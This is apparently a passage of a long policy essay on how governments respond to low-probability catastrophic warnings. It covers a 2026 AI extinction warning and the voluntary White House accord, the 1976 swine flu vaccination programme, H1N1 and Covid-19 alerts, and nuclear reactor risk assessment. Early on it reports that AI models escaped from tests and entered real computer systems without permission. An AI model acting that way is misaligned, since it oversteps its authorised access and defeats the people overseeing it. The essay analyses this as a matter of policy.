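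Similar warnings had attracted far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", his post reached about 1 million in 48 hours.

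Lichtenberg suggests two reasons for the difference. One is that Americans had turned against the AI industry over data centres, which they blamed for rising electricity bills. The other is an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence for or against Coxon's claim.

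The evidence had changed too. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other that summer, that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Someone who became more worried after these events might have been responding sensibly. But a model escaping a test is far less serious than human extinction, and the events alone can't explain why one post drew about 25 times as many views as Leike's.

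### From the post to the accord

Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* describes two American bills. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would establish oversight of advanced AI, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until safety rules were in place.

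The administration was less alarmed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. On 19 September, President Trump proposed an "AI Force" and an "AI Czar", but promised not to hinder the industry's growth. He wrote that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad uses of AI.

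On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

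The administration also told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the name of the technology Sanders wanted to ban.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. The accord remained voluntary but gained deadlines. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

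Opinion polls suggest that voters would have accepted more action. An October poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each, so this result doesn't depend on one pollster's wording.

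Poll respondents who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills, and answering "somewhat concerned" doesn't commit them to anything. Gilens and colleagues reminded people that prevention could mean higher taxes, whereas a general question about the speed of AI involves no such trade-off. To find out whether Coxon's post changed opinion, pollsters would also need answers to the same questions from just before it. Still, the polls count against a simple version of Wiener's claim, because Americans worry about AI catastrophe when asked. They may not care enough to change their votes, though, which is what matters to a politician.

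The sequence fits Jones and Baumgartner's account of attention better than their account of policy, because attention rose suddenly but the main federal result was a set of voluntary promises. One possible explanation, based on Maor's theory, is that a signing ceremony lets a president appear to act while leaving companies to take the blame if their controls fail. Sanders's ban could likewise have been an attempt to stand out. There is no direct evidence of either motive, and both men may simply have supported the policies they thought best.

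### Panic, marketing or neglect

Some critics thought the alarm itself was the problem. Lind (2026) warns in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* against rushing into new regulation. He argues that there is no single AI to regulate, only different tools for medicine, commerce, defence and other uses, and that existing laws can handle them with some changes. Lina Khan, the former Federal Trade Commission chair who had once put the risk of extinction at about 15%, also pointed out that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or unvetted products.

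Existing law probably handles many ordinary harms well, and the prospect of prosecution can deter a company before anything goes wrong. But it does less about a system that escapes from a laboratory before release, because no product has reached the market and no single industry's regulator is responsible. It also can't compensate anyone after extinction. Lind also criticizes voluntary promises, on the grounds that most successful examples of industry self-regulation come from fields where the potential harm to the public is fairly small. That objection applies to the White House accord.

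In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) worries that blind belief in extinction warnings hides real dangers such as economic upheaval. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that readers can worry about both kinds of risk. A legislature, however, may not have time to address both.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, considers cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks, but said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills every human. If he is right, the estimates above 10% are far too high, and any policy that depends on them is misguided.

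Others suspected marketing, since talk of world-ending technology might impress investors and Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. This is hard to believe of Coxon, who left two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity than a post alone, though it doesn't make his estimate accurate. The suspicion is more reasonable about employees who stayed, but saying that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is an unlikely way to promote its shares. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded by calling for a pause in the offering.

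For people who took the warning seriously, the scandal was how little governments did. To test both complaints, suppose a measure removes a tenth of the risk of human extinction. Counting only American lives, at $13 million each, its value would be:

| Chance of extinction without the measure | American lives saved, in expectation | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 million | $44 trillion |
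| 1% | 340,000 | $4.4 trillion |
| 0.1% | 34,000 | $440 billion |
| 0.01% | 3,400 | $44 billion |
| 1 in 30 million | about 1 | $15 million |

(The method is unreliable for sums as large as the top figure, which shows only that the measure would be worth a great deal.)

Suppose a one-year ban on developing more advanced AI would cost 1% of US output, or about $310 billion, and would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. The ban would be worthwhile if the risk without it were above about 0.07%. It would be easily worthwhile on Hubinger's estimate, but an overreaction if the risk were 0.01%. If the ban only moved the work to another country, it would be an overreaction at any probability. The losses might also be much higher than $310 billion, since a ban could delay new medicines.

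However, nobody had adopted a ban. A frightening post is not a measure, so it does not count as an overreaction here. Lind was right to worry that the alarm might lead to one, but the government's response was mild. The accord probably costs little compared with any figure in the table except the last, so it is hard to call an overreaction unless it reassures people so much that they stop asking for something better.

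Whether the response was complacent depends on the available remedies as well as the odds. Even if the chance of catastrophe were only 0.01%, a $10 billion programme that removed a tenth of that risk would be well worth buying. But somebody has to identify such a programme, and Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. That is a reason to be more afraid, but also to doubt that money alone could buy safety quickly. Fortune (2026) complained that the warning left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next"; governments had a similar problem.

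Even so, the government could have taken two modest steps. It could have made the audits compulsory, which need not cost much more than voluntary ones, and paid for research into the missing plan. Nobody has measured how much either would reduce the risk. But for anyone who puts the risk at 0.1% or more, a small reduction would justify the expense, and stopping at voluntary promises looks complacent. For someone who shares Marcus's view, the accord may already be enough.

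### A warning with a remedy

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI warned in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, which might have helped attackers.

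Engineers already had a replacement in post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The newly discovered weaknesses do not affect the latest US versions. Both companies brought their own switch to these standards forward to the first half of 2027.

| | September's extinction warning | December's cryptography warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | AI could kill everyone, perhaps within a decade | Some cryptography now in use has weaknesses |
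| **Outside check** | Nobody can confirm the probability | Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the finding |
| **Remedy** | No agreed method of control | Switch to existing post-quantum standards |
| **Who must act** | Governments and competing companies | People who run networks and write software |

The agencies could therefore give precise advice. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the British agency considered the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat to the public.

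"Accelerate immediately" and "no immediate threat" can both be right, because replacing cryptography throughout a large network takes a long time and operators need to start well before an attack is likely. An attacker can also record secret messages now and decrypt them years later, so the most sensitive networks have the most reason to hurry. The agencies distinguished the size of the present danger from the urgency of the work, a distinction that was often missing in September.

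Investors reacted more sharply. Bitcoin's price fell, even though the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard that banks and other online financial services use. Bitcoin's owners still had some reason to worry, because Bitcoin uses a different kind of cryptography to prove who owns each coin, and the companies had not said which algorithms were weak. If Bitcoin's was among them, a thief might eventually be able to forge an owner's signature, and Bitcoin has no central operator who could order everyone to upgrade.

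An investor with a large share of their savings in Bitcoin could sensibly sell some because of a small chance of such a loss, while a bank customer had no reason to do anything. Whether the market as a whole overreacted depends on which algorithms the models broke, and investors did not know that when they sold.

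## Pandemic alerts and the cycle of panic and neglect

Public health agencies often have to act on warnings that may come to nothing, and their main tool is the alert system. Doctors and laboratories report unusual cases, officials compare the reports with a scale of alert levels, and a higher level leads to stronger measures, such as ordering a vaccine. Officials may take measures that the disease doesn't warrant, and the usual example is the American swine flu programme of 1976. They may also see the signs and do little until only drastic measures are left, and Britain's response to Covid-19 is a good example.

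### Swine flu at Fort Dix

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began falling ill with respiratory infections. Many had an ordinary strain of influenza called Victoria, but four had swine flu, including a man who died after refusing to go to hospital and joining an overnight hike. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the US health secretary, reconstructs what the government did next.

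The virus appeared to have passed from person to person, and people under 50 probably had no specific antibodies against it. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 20 million people, including 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the new strain. But by March, investigators had found no human outbreak anywhere else in the world.

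On 10 March, the outside experts who advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met to decide what to recommend. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. None of them said so at the meeting, because they regarded such figures as personal judgement rather than science. Few of them expected the virus to be as deadly as the 1918 flu, but they didn't separate the chance of that from the chance that the virus would spread.

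That distinction makes a large difference. The CDC's director, David Sencer, put the American death rate in 1918 at more than 400 per 100,000. The same rate in 1976 would have meant about 850,000 deaths:

| Chance of a pandemic | Chance that it is as deadly as 1918 | Combined chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 340 |
| 20% | 2% | 0.4% | 3,400 |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 34,000 |

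(These figures leave out deaths in a milder pandemic.)

The advisers' doubts disappeared as the warning moved up through the government. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered "unknown". Mathews then told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He later explained that any probability above zero was enough to act on, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a 2% or 5% chance had seemed too small to spend money on.

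Sencer's memorandum also presented two decisions, whether to produce the vaccine and whether to begin mass vaccination, as a single "go or no go" choice. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs, which they had to order within about two weeks to have enough vaccine for the next flu season. The decision to start injections could have waited, because nobody could be vaccinated before the summer. One of President Gerald Ford's aides called the memo "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford turned it down.

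On 24 March, Ford asked a group of experts for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then asked for objections, and nobody spoke, though one expert later regretted not telling him to hold off on vaccination until the threat was clearly real. That day Ford announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". Britain had the same evidence and settled for a small stockpile and a programme for high-risk groups. Canada's national advisers recommended vaccinating about half the population.

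### The vaccinations and the halt

Problems began before public vaccination started. In June, field trials showed that a single dose did not work well in children. Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, and the vaccine stayed in bulk storage until Congress made the federal government the defendant in any claims.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. A CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day. If a million of them received a harmless injection, more than 100 would die within a day. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have explained this before the programme started.

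In late November, doctors in Minnesota reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in vaccinated people. A CDC survey of neurologists in 11 states suggested that vaccination increased the risk, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. By then, swine flu had reappeared in only one person with no direct link to pigs, in Missouri.

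By January, the estimated risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. For 40 million vaccinated people, that means roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a similar later estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations.

Such a small risk would hardly have mattered in a deadly pandemic, but none was in sight, so stopping made sense. The halt went too far, however, because it also held back the Victoria flu vaccine, which manufacturers had combined with the swine flu vaccine in doses for elderly and chronically ill people. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release the combined doses. He released them in February, for high-risk groups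 only.

### The missing review

At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. In April he wrote to Sencer recommending that vaccination wait for another outbreak, and suggested that the government could still hold back if none had appeared by September. By then the southern hemisphere's winter flu season would have provided evidence about whether the virus was spreading.

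The programme had no review set for a fixed date between making the vaccine and giving it, with agreement beforehand on what evidence would lead officials to start injections or to store the vaccine. Sencer maintained that officials had reconsidered the programme in June, July and December. But in June, although the virus was still absent and the children's doses had failed, the advisers voted to continue, partly because state officials said their plans had gone too far to change. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that a review is of little use unless people have written down their assumptions at the start, including mundane ones such as one dose per child. They also think the advisers should have said in advance what evidence would change the plan and what they would do instead.

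Sencer had a serious argument against waiting. Immunity takes two weeks to develop after an injection, while flu develops within days of infection and can cross the country by plane. His staff expected vaccination to take two or three months and a pandemic strain to become widespread in less than two. Sceptical state officials thought they could vaccinate everyone in six weeks to two months. The programme's actual pace partly supports Sencer. In the second week of November, it vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate it would have needed about 23 weeks to use the 146 million doses on order. People would presumably have got vaccinated faster if their neighbours had been dying, but nobody knows how much faster.

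The choice between vaccinating early and waiting depended heavily on that speed. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 107 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome, at the rate found later. Suppose the vaccine worked perfectly, and storing it until a second outbreak would still have saved nine-tenths of the lives at risk. At the lowest odds in the table, vaccinating early would then have saved only 34 more people than waiting, fewer than the side effect would have killed. If waiting would have saved only half, vaccinating early would have saved 170 more, making it slightly better than waiting. At the highest odds, vaccinating early would have been much better in both cases.

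A full programme was therefore not absurd in March, when nobody knew about the side effect. It was much harder to justify in October, after six more months without an outbreak. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, still held that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That is a good argument for making the vaccine but a weaker one for injecting it, because the government could store unused doses but could not undo an injection.

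### Spread and severity in 2009

Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the 1978 study, later chaired a committee that reviewed how the World Health Organization (WHO) had handled another swine flu, the H1N1 pandemic of 2009. At the time of the pandemic, WHO had six alert phases, based on where a virus was spreading. Phase 5 meant sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6, a full pandemic, meant sustained outbreaks in at least one country in another region as well. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that whether an outbreak counted as a pandemic depended on how far the virus had spread, not on how lethal it was. A mild virus could therefore reach the same phase as the virus of 1918. WHO declared phase 6 in June 2009, and most people who caught the virus had a mild illness.

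Critics accused WHO of removing references to severity from its guidelines that April, just before the outbreak became widely known. WHO denied this, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010). Some suspected that drug companies had influenced the declaration. Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, rejected that theory but still thought WHO had overreacted. Inside Story quotes them blaming WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans".

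The committee's preliminary report cleared WHO of malfeasance, according to *Committee nears final review of WHO performance on H1N1 pandemic* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2011). *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed* (Cheng, 2011) reports that the draft called the pandemic definition and phases "needlessly complex" and criticised WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret. The draft also found that WHO had performed well in many ways, and warned that tens of millions of people could die in a severe outbreak. The committee was therefore worried about complacency before a severe pandemic, while the public argument was about overreaction to a mild one.

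One reason to define the phases by spread was that laboratories can confirm within days that a virus has reached another country, while its death rate takes longer to establish. Early figures can be far too high because doctors test the sickest patients first. If WHO waited for a reliable death rate, its alert could come too late. WHO could have raised the alert for spread immediately and published a separate, provisional estimate of severity, so that governments could start preparing but save their most burdensome measures for a virus that looked dangerous.

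### Covid-19 and the wrong plan

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index, which compared 195 countries' ability to deal with epidemics, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. The United States then recorded over a million Covid-19 deaths, more than any other country, and Britain had one of the higher death rates in western Europe. Death rates are an imperfect test of the index because they also depend on a population's age and health and on how carefully a country counts deaths. But a high score didn't guarantee a good response. Assessors can check that a country has laboratories and a plan much more easily than they can tell whether its leaders will act in time.

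The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in 2024, found that the British government had prepared for an influenza pandemic and had given too little thought to preventing the spread of a different virus. It was reasonable to plan for flu, which had caused most recent pandemics, but the government should not have planned for little else. According to a 2016 national exercise called Cygnus, Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe flu pandemic either.

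The Inquiry's second report examined ministers' decisions after the virus arrived. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the report found that all four UK governments failed to appreciate the threat in early 2020, and that "misleading assurances" from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared made matters worse. A mandatory lockdown had become unavoidable by the time anyone considered it.

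The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls the response "too little, too late". It concludes that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the Inquiry thought Britain might have avoided a lockdown if voluntary steps, such as social distancing and isolating people with symptoms, had begun before 16 March 2020.

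Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* puts the number of avoidable deaths from the delayed lockdown at 23,000. Garden Court North's lawyers represent bereaved families, but the figure comes from modelling that the Inquiry itself used, of what would have happened in England if the first lockdown had started a week earlier. The estimate can't be checked directly, but the mechanism is simple. If infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week, and measures that would have been enough at the start of the week may not be enough by the end. Early complacency can therefore make severe restrictions necessary later.

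### Money between crises

In 2017, Jim Kim, then president of the World Bank, described how governments fund preparedness as a cycle of "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". They spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends. The Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014 killed 11,310 people and cost $2.2 billion in lost output in 2015 alone, according to Global Health NOW's *A New Mindset for Health Security* (2017). The World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) reported a working group's finding that most countries were still not adequately prepared, despite some progress since the recent epidemics. To break the cycle, the group wanted each country to draw up a plan with priorities and costs, so that a finance minister would know what to fund even when there was no outbreak.

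Money for flu vaccination became harder to get soon after the 1976 programme. Ford asked for $135 million for swine flu on 24 March 1976 and signed the appropriation 22 days later. In February 1978, the next administration asked for $15 million, a ninth as much, to help states vaccinate elderly and chronically ill people against flu. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a programme "from the same folks who brought us swine flu", and Congress had still not approved it when Neustadt and Fineberg finished their study. The panic had helped to cause the neglect by damaging the reputation of the people who later had to ask for money.

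Spending more during an outbreak is sensible because the danger is greater, but it is a mistake to treat quiet years as evidence that the danger has gone. The world had flu pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and then Covid-19, or about one every 20 years. At that rate, any given decade has a 60% chance of passing without a pandemic, so ten quiet years are very weak evidence about the next ten. Because voters rarely reward prevention, a preparedness budget that politicians must justify again each year is likely to shrink during such a decade.

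### The new rules

WHO's members have changed the alert system since Covid-19. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs international health alerts, took effect for most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The highest alert used to be a "public health emergency of international concern". The amendments add a level above it, the "pandemic emergency", for communicable diseases. The disease must be spreading widely across countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so, and it must require a coordinated international response.

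This is a better definition than the one in use in 2009, because a virus that spread everywhere and did little harm would not qualify. The words "high risk" also allow WHO to act before hospitals are full, but the definition sets no threshold for how high the risk has to be. Two advisers who agreed that a virus had a 10% chance of overwhelming hospitals could still disagree about whether to declare an emergency. If they kept their figures to themselves, as the advisers did in 1976, nobody else would know the reason for their disagreement.

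The second change is unfinished. WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. They disagree over what countries that supply samples should receive in return. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reported in September that one of the agreement's architects was more worried about delay.

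In November, after two weeks of talks in Geneva, a Brazilian ambassador described considerable progress on access and benefit sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027, two years after the agreement's adoption. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

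Britain has meanwhile resumed pandemic exercises, holding a national one called Pegasus in autumn 2025. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) includes a public dashboard that tracks what the government has done about the Inquiry's proposals. A dashboard can't make ministers act, but it makes neglect easier to spot, which might have helped after Cygnus.

### What carries over to AI

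The most useful lesson for AI is to separate preparing a measure from using it. Take the imaginary $1 billion pause that would prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe. Suppose a government could spend $20 million getting ready for it, by drafting the legal powers, finding out which hospitals and power companies rely on the AI system, and practising a shutdown. Suppose also that if a catastrophe were coming, there would be a 50% chance of a warning early enough for the pause to work. The government could then pause now, or prepare and pause only if the warning came:

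| Probability of catastrophe | Net result of pausing now | Net result of preparing and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$0.9 billion | +$0.03 billion |
| 0.1% | breaks even | +$0.5 billion |
| 1% | +$9 billion | +$5 billion |

Preparing is worth its cost at any probability above about 0.004%. Above about 0.2%, pausing immediately has a higher expected value than waiting for a warning, because half of all catastrophes would arrive without a usable one. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. In the top row, even a 3% chance of an unnecessary $1 billion pause would eliminate the gain.

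Alert levels for AI should also measure spread and severity separately. A fault in a chatbot that a billion people use might be widespread but trivial, while a model that helps one person make a virus could cause a catastrophe after a single use. An agency that graded incidents only by the number of users affected would repeat the mistake of 2009. Any agency handling these alerts would also need to set a date for reviewing each emergency measure, record the assumptions behind it, and keep its staff funded through years when nothing goes wrong. Otherwise its specialists might leave before the government needs them.

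The comparison with pandemics has limits. The advisers of 1976 couldn't agree on the odds even with several past pandemics to learn from, and AI has no such record. Officials can also store vaccine while they wait for evidence, but there is no proven equivalent for an AI system that has escaped human control. The 50% chance of a timely warning is the least certain number in the example. If loss of control came without warning, preparing to pause later would be worthless against it, and the government would have to choose between pausing now and accepting the risk.

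If someone used AI to design a virus and released it, the resulting catastrophe would itself be a pandemic, and health authorities would have to respond with the same laboratories, vaccine factories and alert levels they use for natural ones. Money spent on these defenses would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon, since natural pandemics will keep coming.

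## Nuclear accident odds, layered defences and the cost of fear

The flu advisers of 1976 kept their odds private, but a few months earlier America's nuclear regulator had published precise odds of a reactor disaster and announced that they were very low. Just over three years later, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary that contained them, though it still uses the method behind them.

That method, probabilistic risk assessment, calculates how often a system will have an accident from the failure rates of its parts and the ways failures combine. It works even for an accident that has never happened, because pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to count. For example, *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide, Gentillon and colleagues, 2005) analysed the times when American nuclear plants lost power from the grid between 1986 and 2004.

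### From a power cut to a meltdown

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat. The cooling pumps need electricity. If the grid fails, diesel generators should start, and if they don't, batteries keep essential equipment running for a few hours. An event tree begins with a fault such as the grid failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works.

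Suppose the grid fails once every 20 years, the generators fail to start 1 time in 100, and power then comes back too late 1 time in 10. If the core melts, the containment building around it fails to hold the radioactivity 1 time in 10. (These figures are invented.)

| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.05 × 0.99 | about 1 in 20 |
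| Generators fail, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| Core melts, containment holds | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| Core melts, containment fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 |

The last two rows add up to one meltdown every 20,000 years.

Engineers get the figure for the generators from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. If the plant has two generators and each fails to start 1 time in 20, both will fail by coincidence 1 time in 400. But a flood or a batch of bad fuel could stop both at once. If that happens 3 times in 400, the total is 4 in 400, or 1 in 100. An analyst who forgot the flood and the fuel would think this meltdown four times rarer than it is. A full assessment does this for thousands of accident paths and adds up the results.

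### One reactor and 440 reactors

Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. Its operator has about a 0.1% chance of seeing an accident in a decade, and could easily conclude from a quiet career that accidents don't happen. But the world has many reactors. IAEA (2026) figures, from the United Nations' nuclear agency, list 415 in operation and 23 suspended, or roughly 440. Over ten years, the expected number of core-damage accidents is

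440 × 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.44

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.44), or about 36%. At 1 in a million per reactor, the chance would be 0.4%. The calculation assumes that reactors are equally risky and fail independently. Neither is true, but it gives a sense of scale.

The operating record of commercial reactors offers a rough check on estimates of accident risk. They have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and have had three famous meltdown accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. With only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of one in a million per reactor-year.

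### Reactors and meteors

American officials nevertheless believed for years that the odds of a major accident were one in a million, mostly based on expert opinion. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes their early attempts to calculate the odds. One contractor's estimate allowed for a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year if the country built 1,000 reactors. Another, far more optimistic, implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. General Electric, which made reactors, put the odds of one type of shutdown failure at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while outside experts put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A government adviser called the company's figures "fake probabilities".

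In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate the odds of a nuclear accident properly. His team's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after it took over regulation, put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, 50 times higher than the figure officials were used to.

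Few readers of the executive summary would have come away with that impression. Its figures for the 100 American reactors expected by about 1980 included these:

| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| A core melts at one of the 100 reactors | 1 in 200 |
| A reactor accident soon kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 |
| A reactor accident soon kills 1,000 or more people | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A meteor kills 1,000 or more people in the United States | 1 in 1,000,000 |
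| A particular person living near a reactor dies in an accident there | 1 in 5 billion |

The figures are consistent, because Rasmussen's team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. But someone who hears "as likely as a meteor" will picture a different danger from someone who hears "1 in 200" a year, which is a 14% chance over 30 years.

The comparison with meteors also counted only people who died soon after an accident. Elsewhere, the summary describes an accident that would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which could add up to thousands. The chance of such an accident is 1 in a million per reactor per year, or 1 in 10,000 for 100 reactors, which is 100 times the chance of the deadly meteor.

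Wellock traces the comparisons to James Ramey, a commissioner who saw their value for public relations. The comparisons set well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, beside Rasmussen's much less certain calculations. The summary did give the probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five in either direction.

Misgivings in Congress led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to appoint a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. Rasmussen's team had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and struggled to quantify single causes that disable several safeguards. The team may also have overstated some risks, because it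 gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The electricity industry also critiqued the study, and *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that it was at most four times too optimistic and was most likely too pessimistic.

Lewis and colleagues said the executive summary described the study poorly, but they considered the method sound. Where data were missing, they advised analysts to map the possible accidents anyway and say what they didn't know, "without pressure to quantify" it.

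In January 1979, the Commission accepted these findings. In a policy statement, it withdrew any endorsement of the summary, said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, and backed wider use of the method. An agency lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), later sent the statement to licensing officials. On television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers that some of the government's reassurance had been "unfounded". That was fair, because the Commission had known less than it claimed, but it gave no reason to think reactors were more dangerous than before.

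### What Three Mile Island vindicated

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but very little radioactivity got out.

Regulators had concentrated on huge pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission's priorities didn't reflect this. By the time of the accident, this useful part of the study had been in print for more than three years, while people argued about its comparison of reactor risks with meteor strikes.

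The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history page, *The Reactor Safety Study*, says that the policy statement had made staff wary of the method and that the inquiries after the accident brought it back. By 1982 the agency was using it to review designs and decide what to inspect. The size of the total risk matters less for that work, because an engineer who finds that small leaks contribute more to it than large ones knows where to spend money whether the total is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000.

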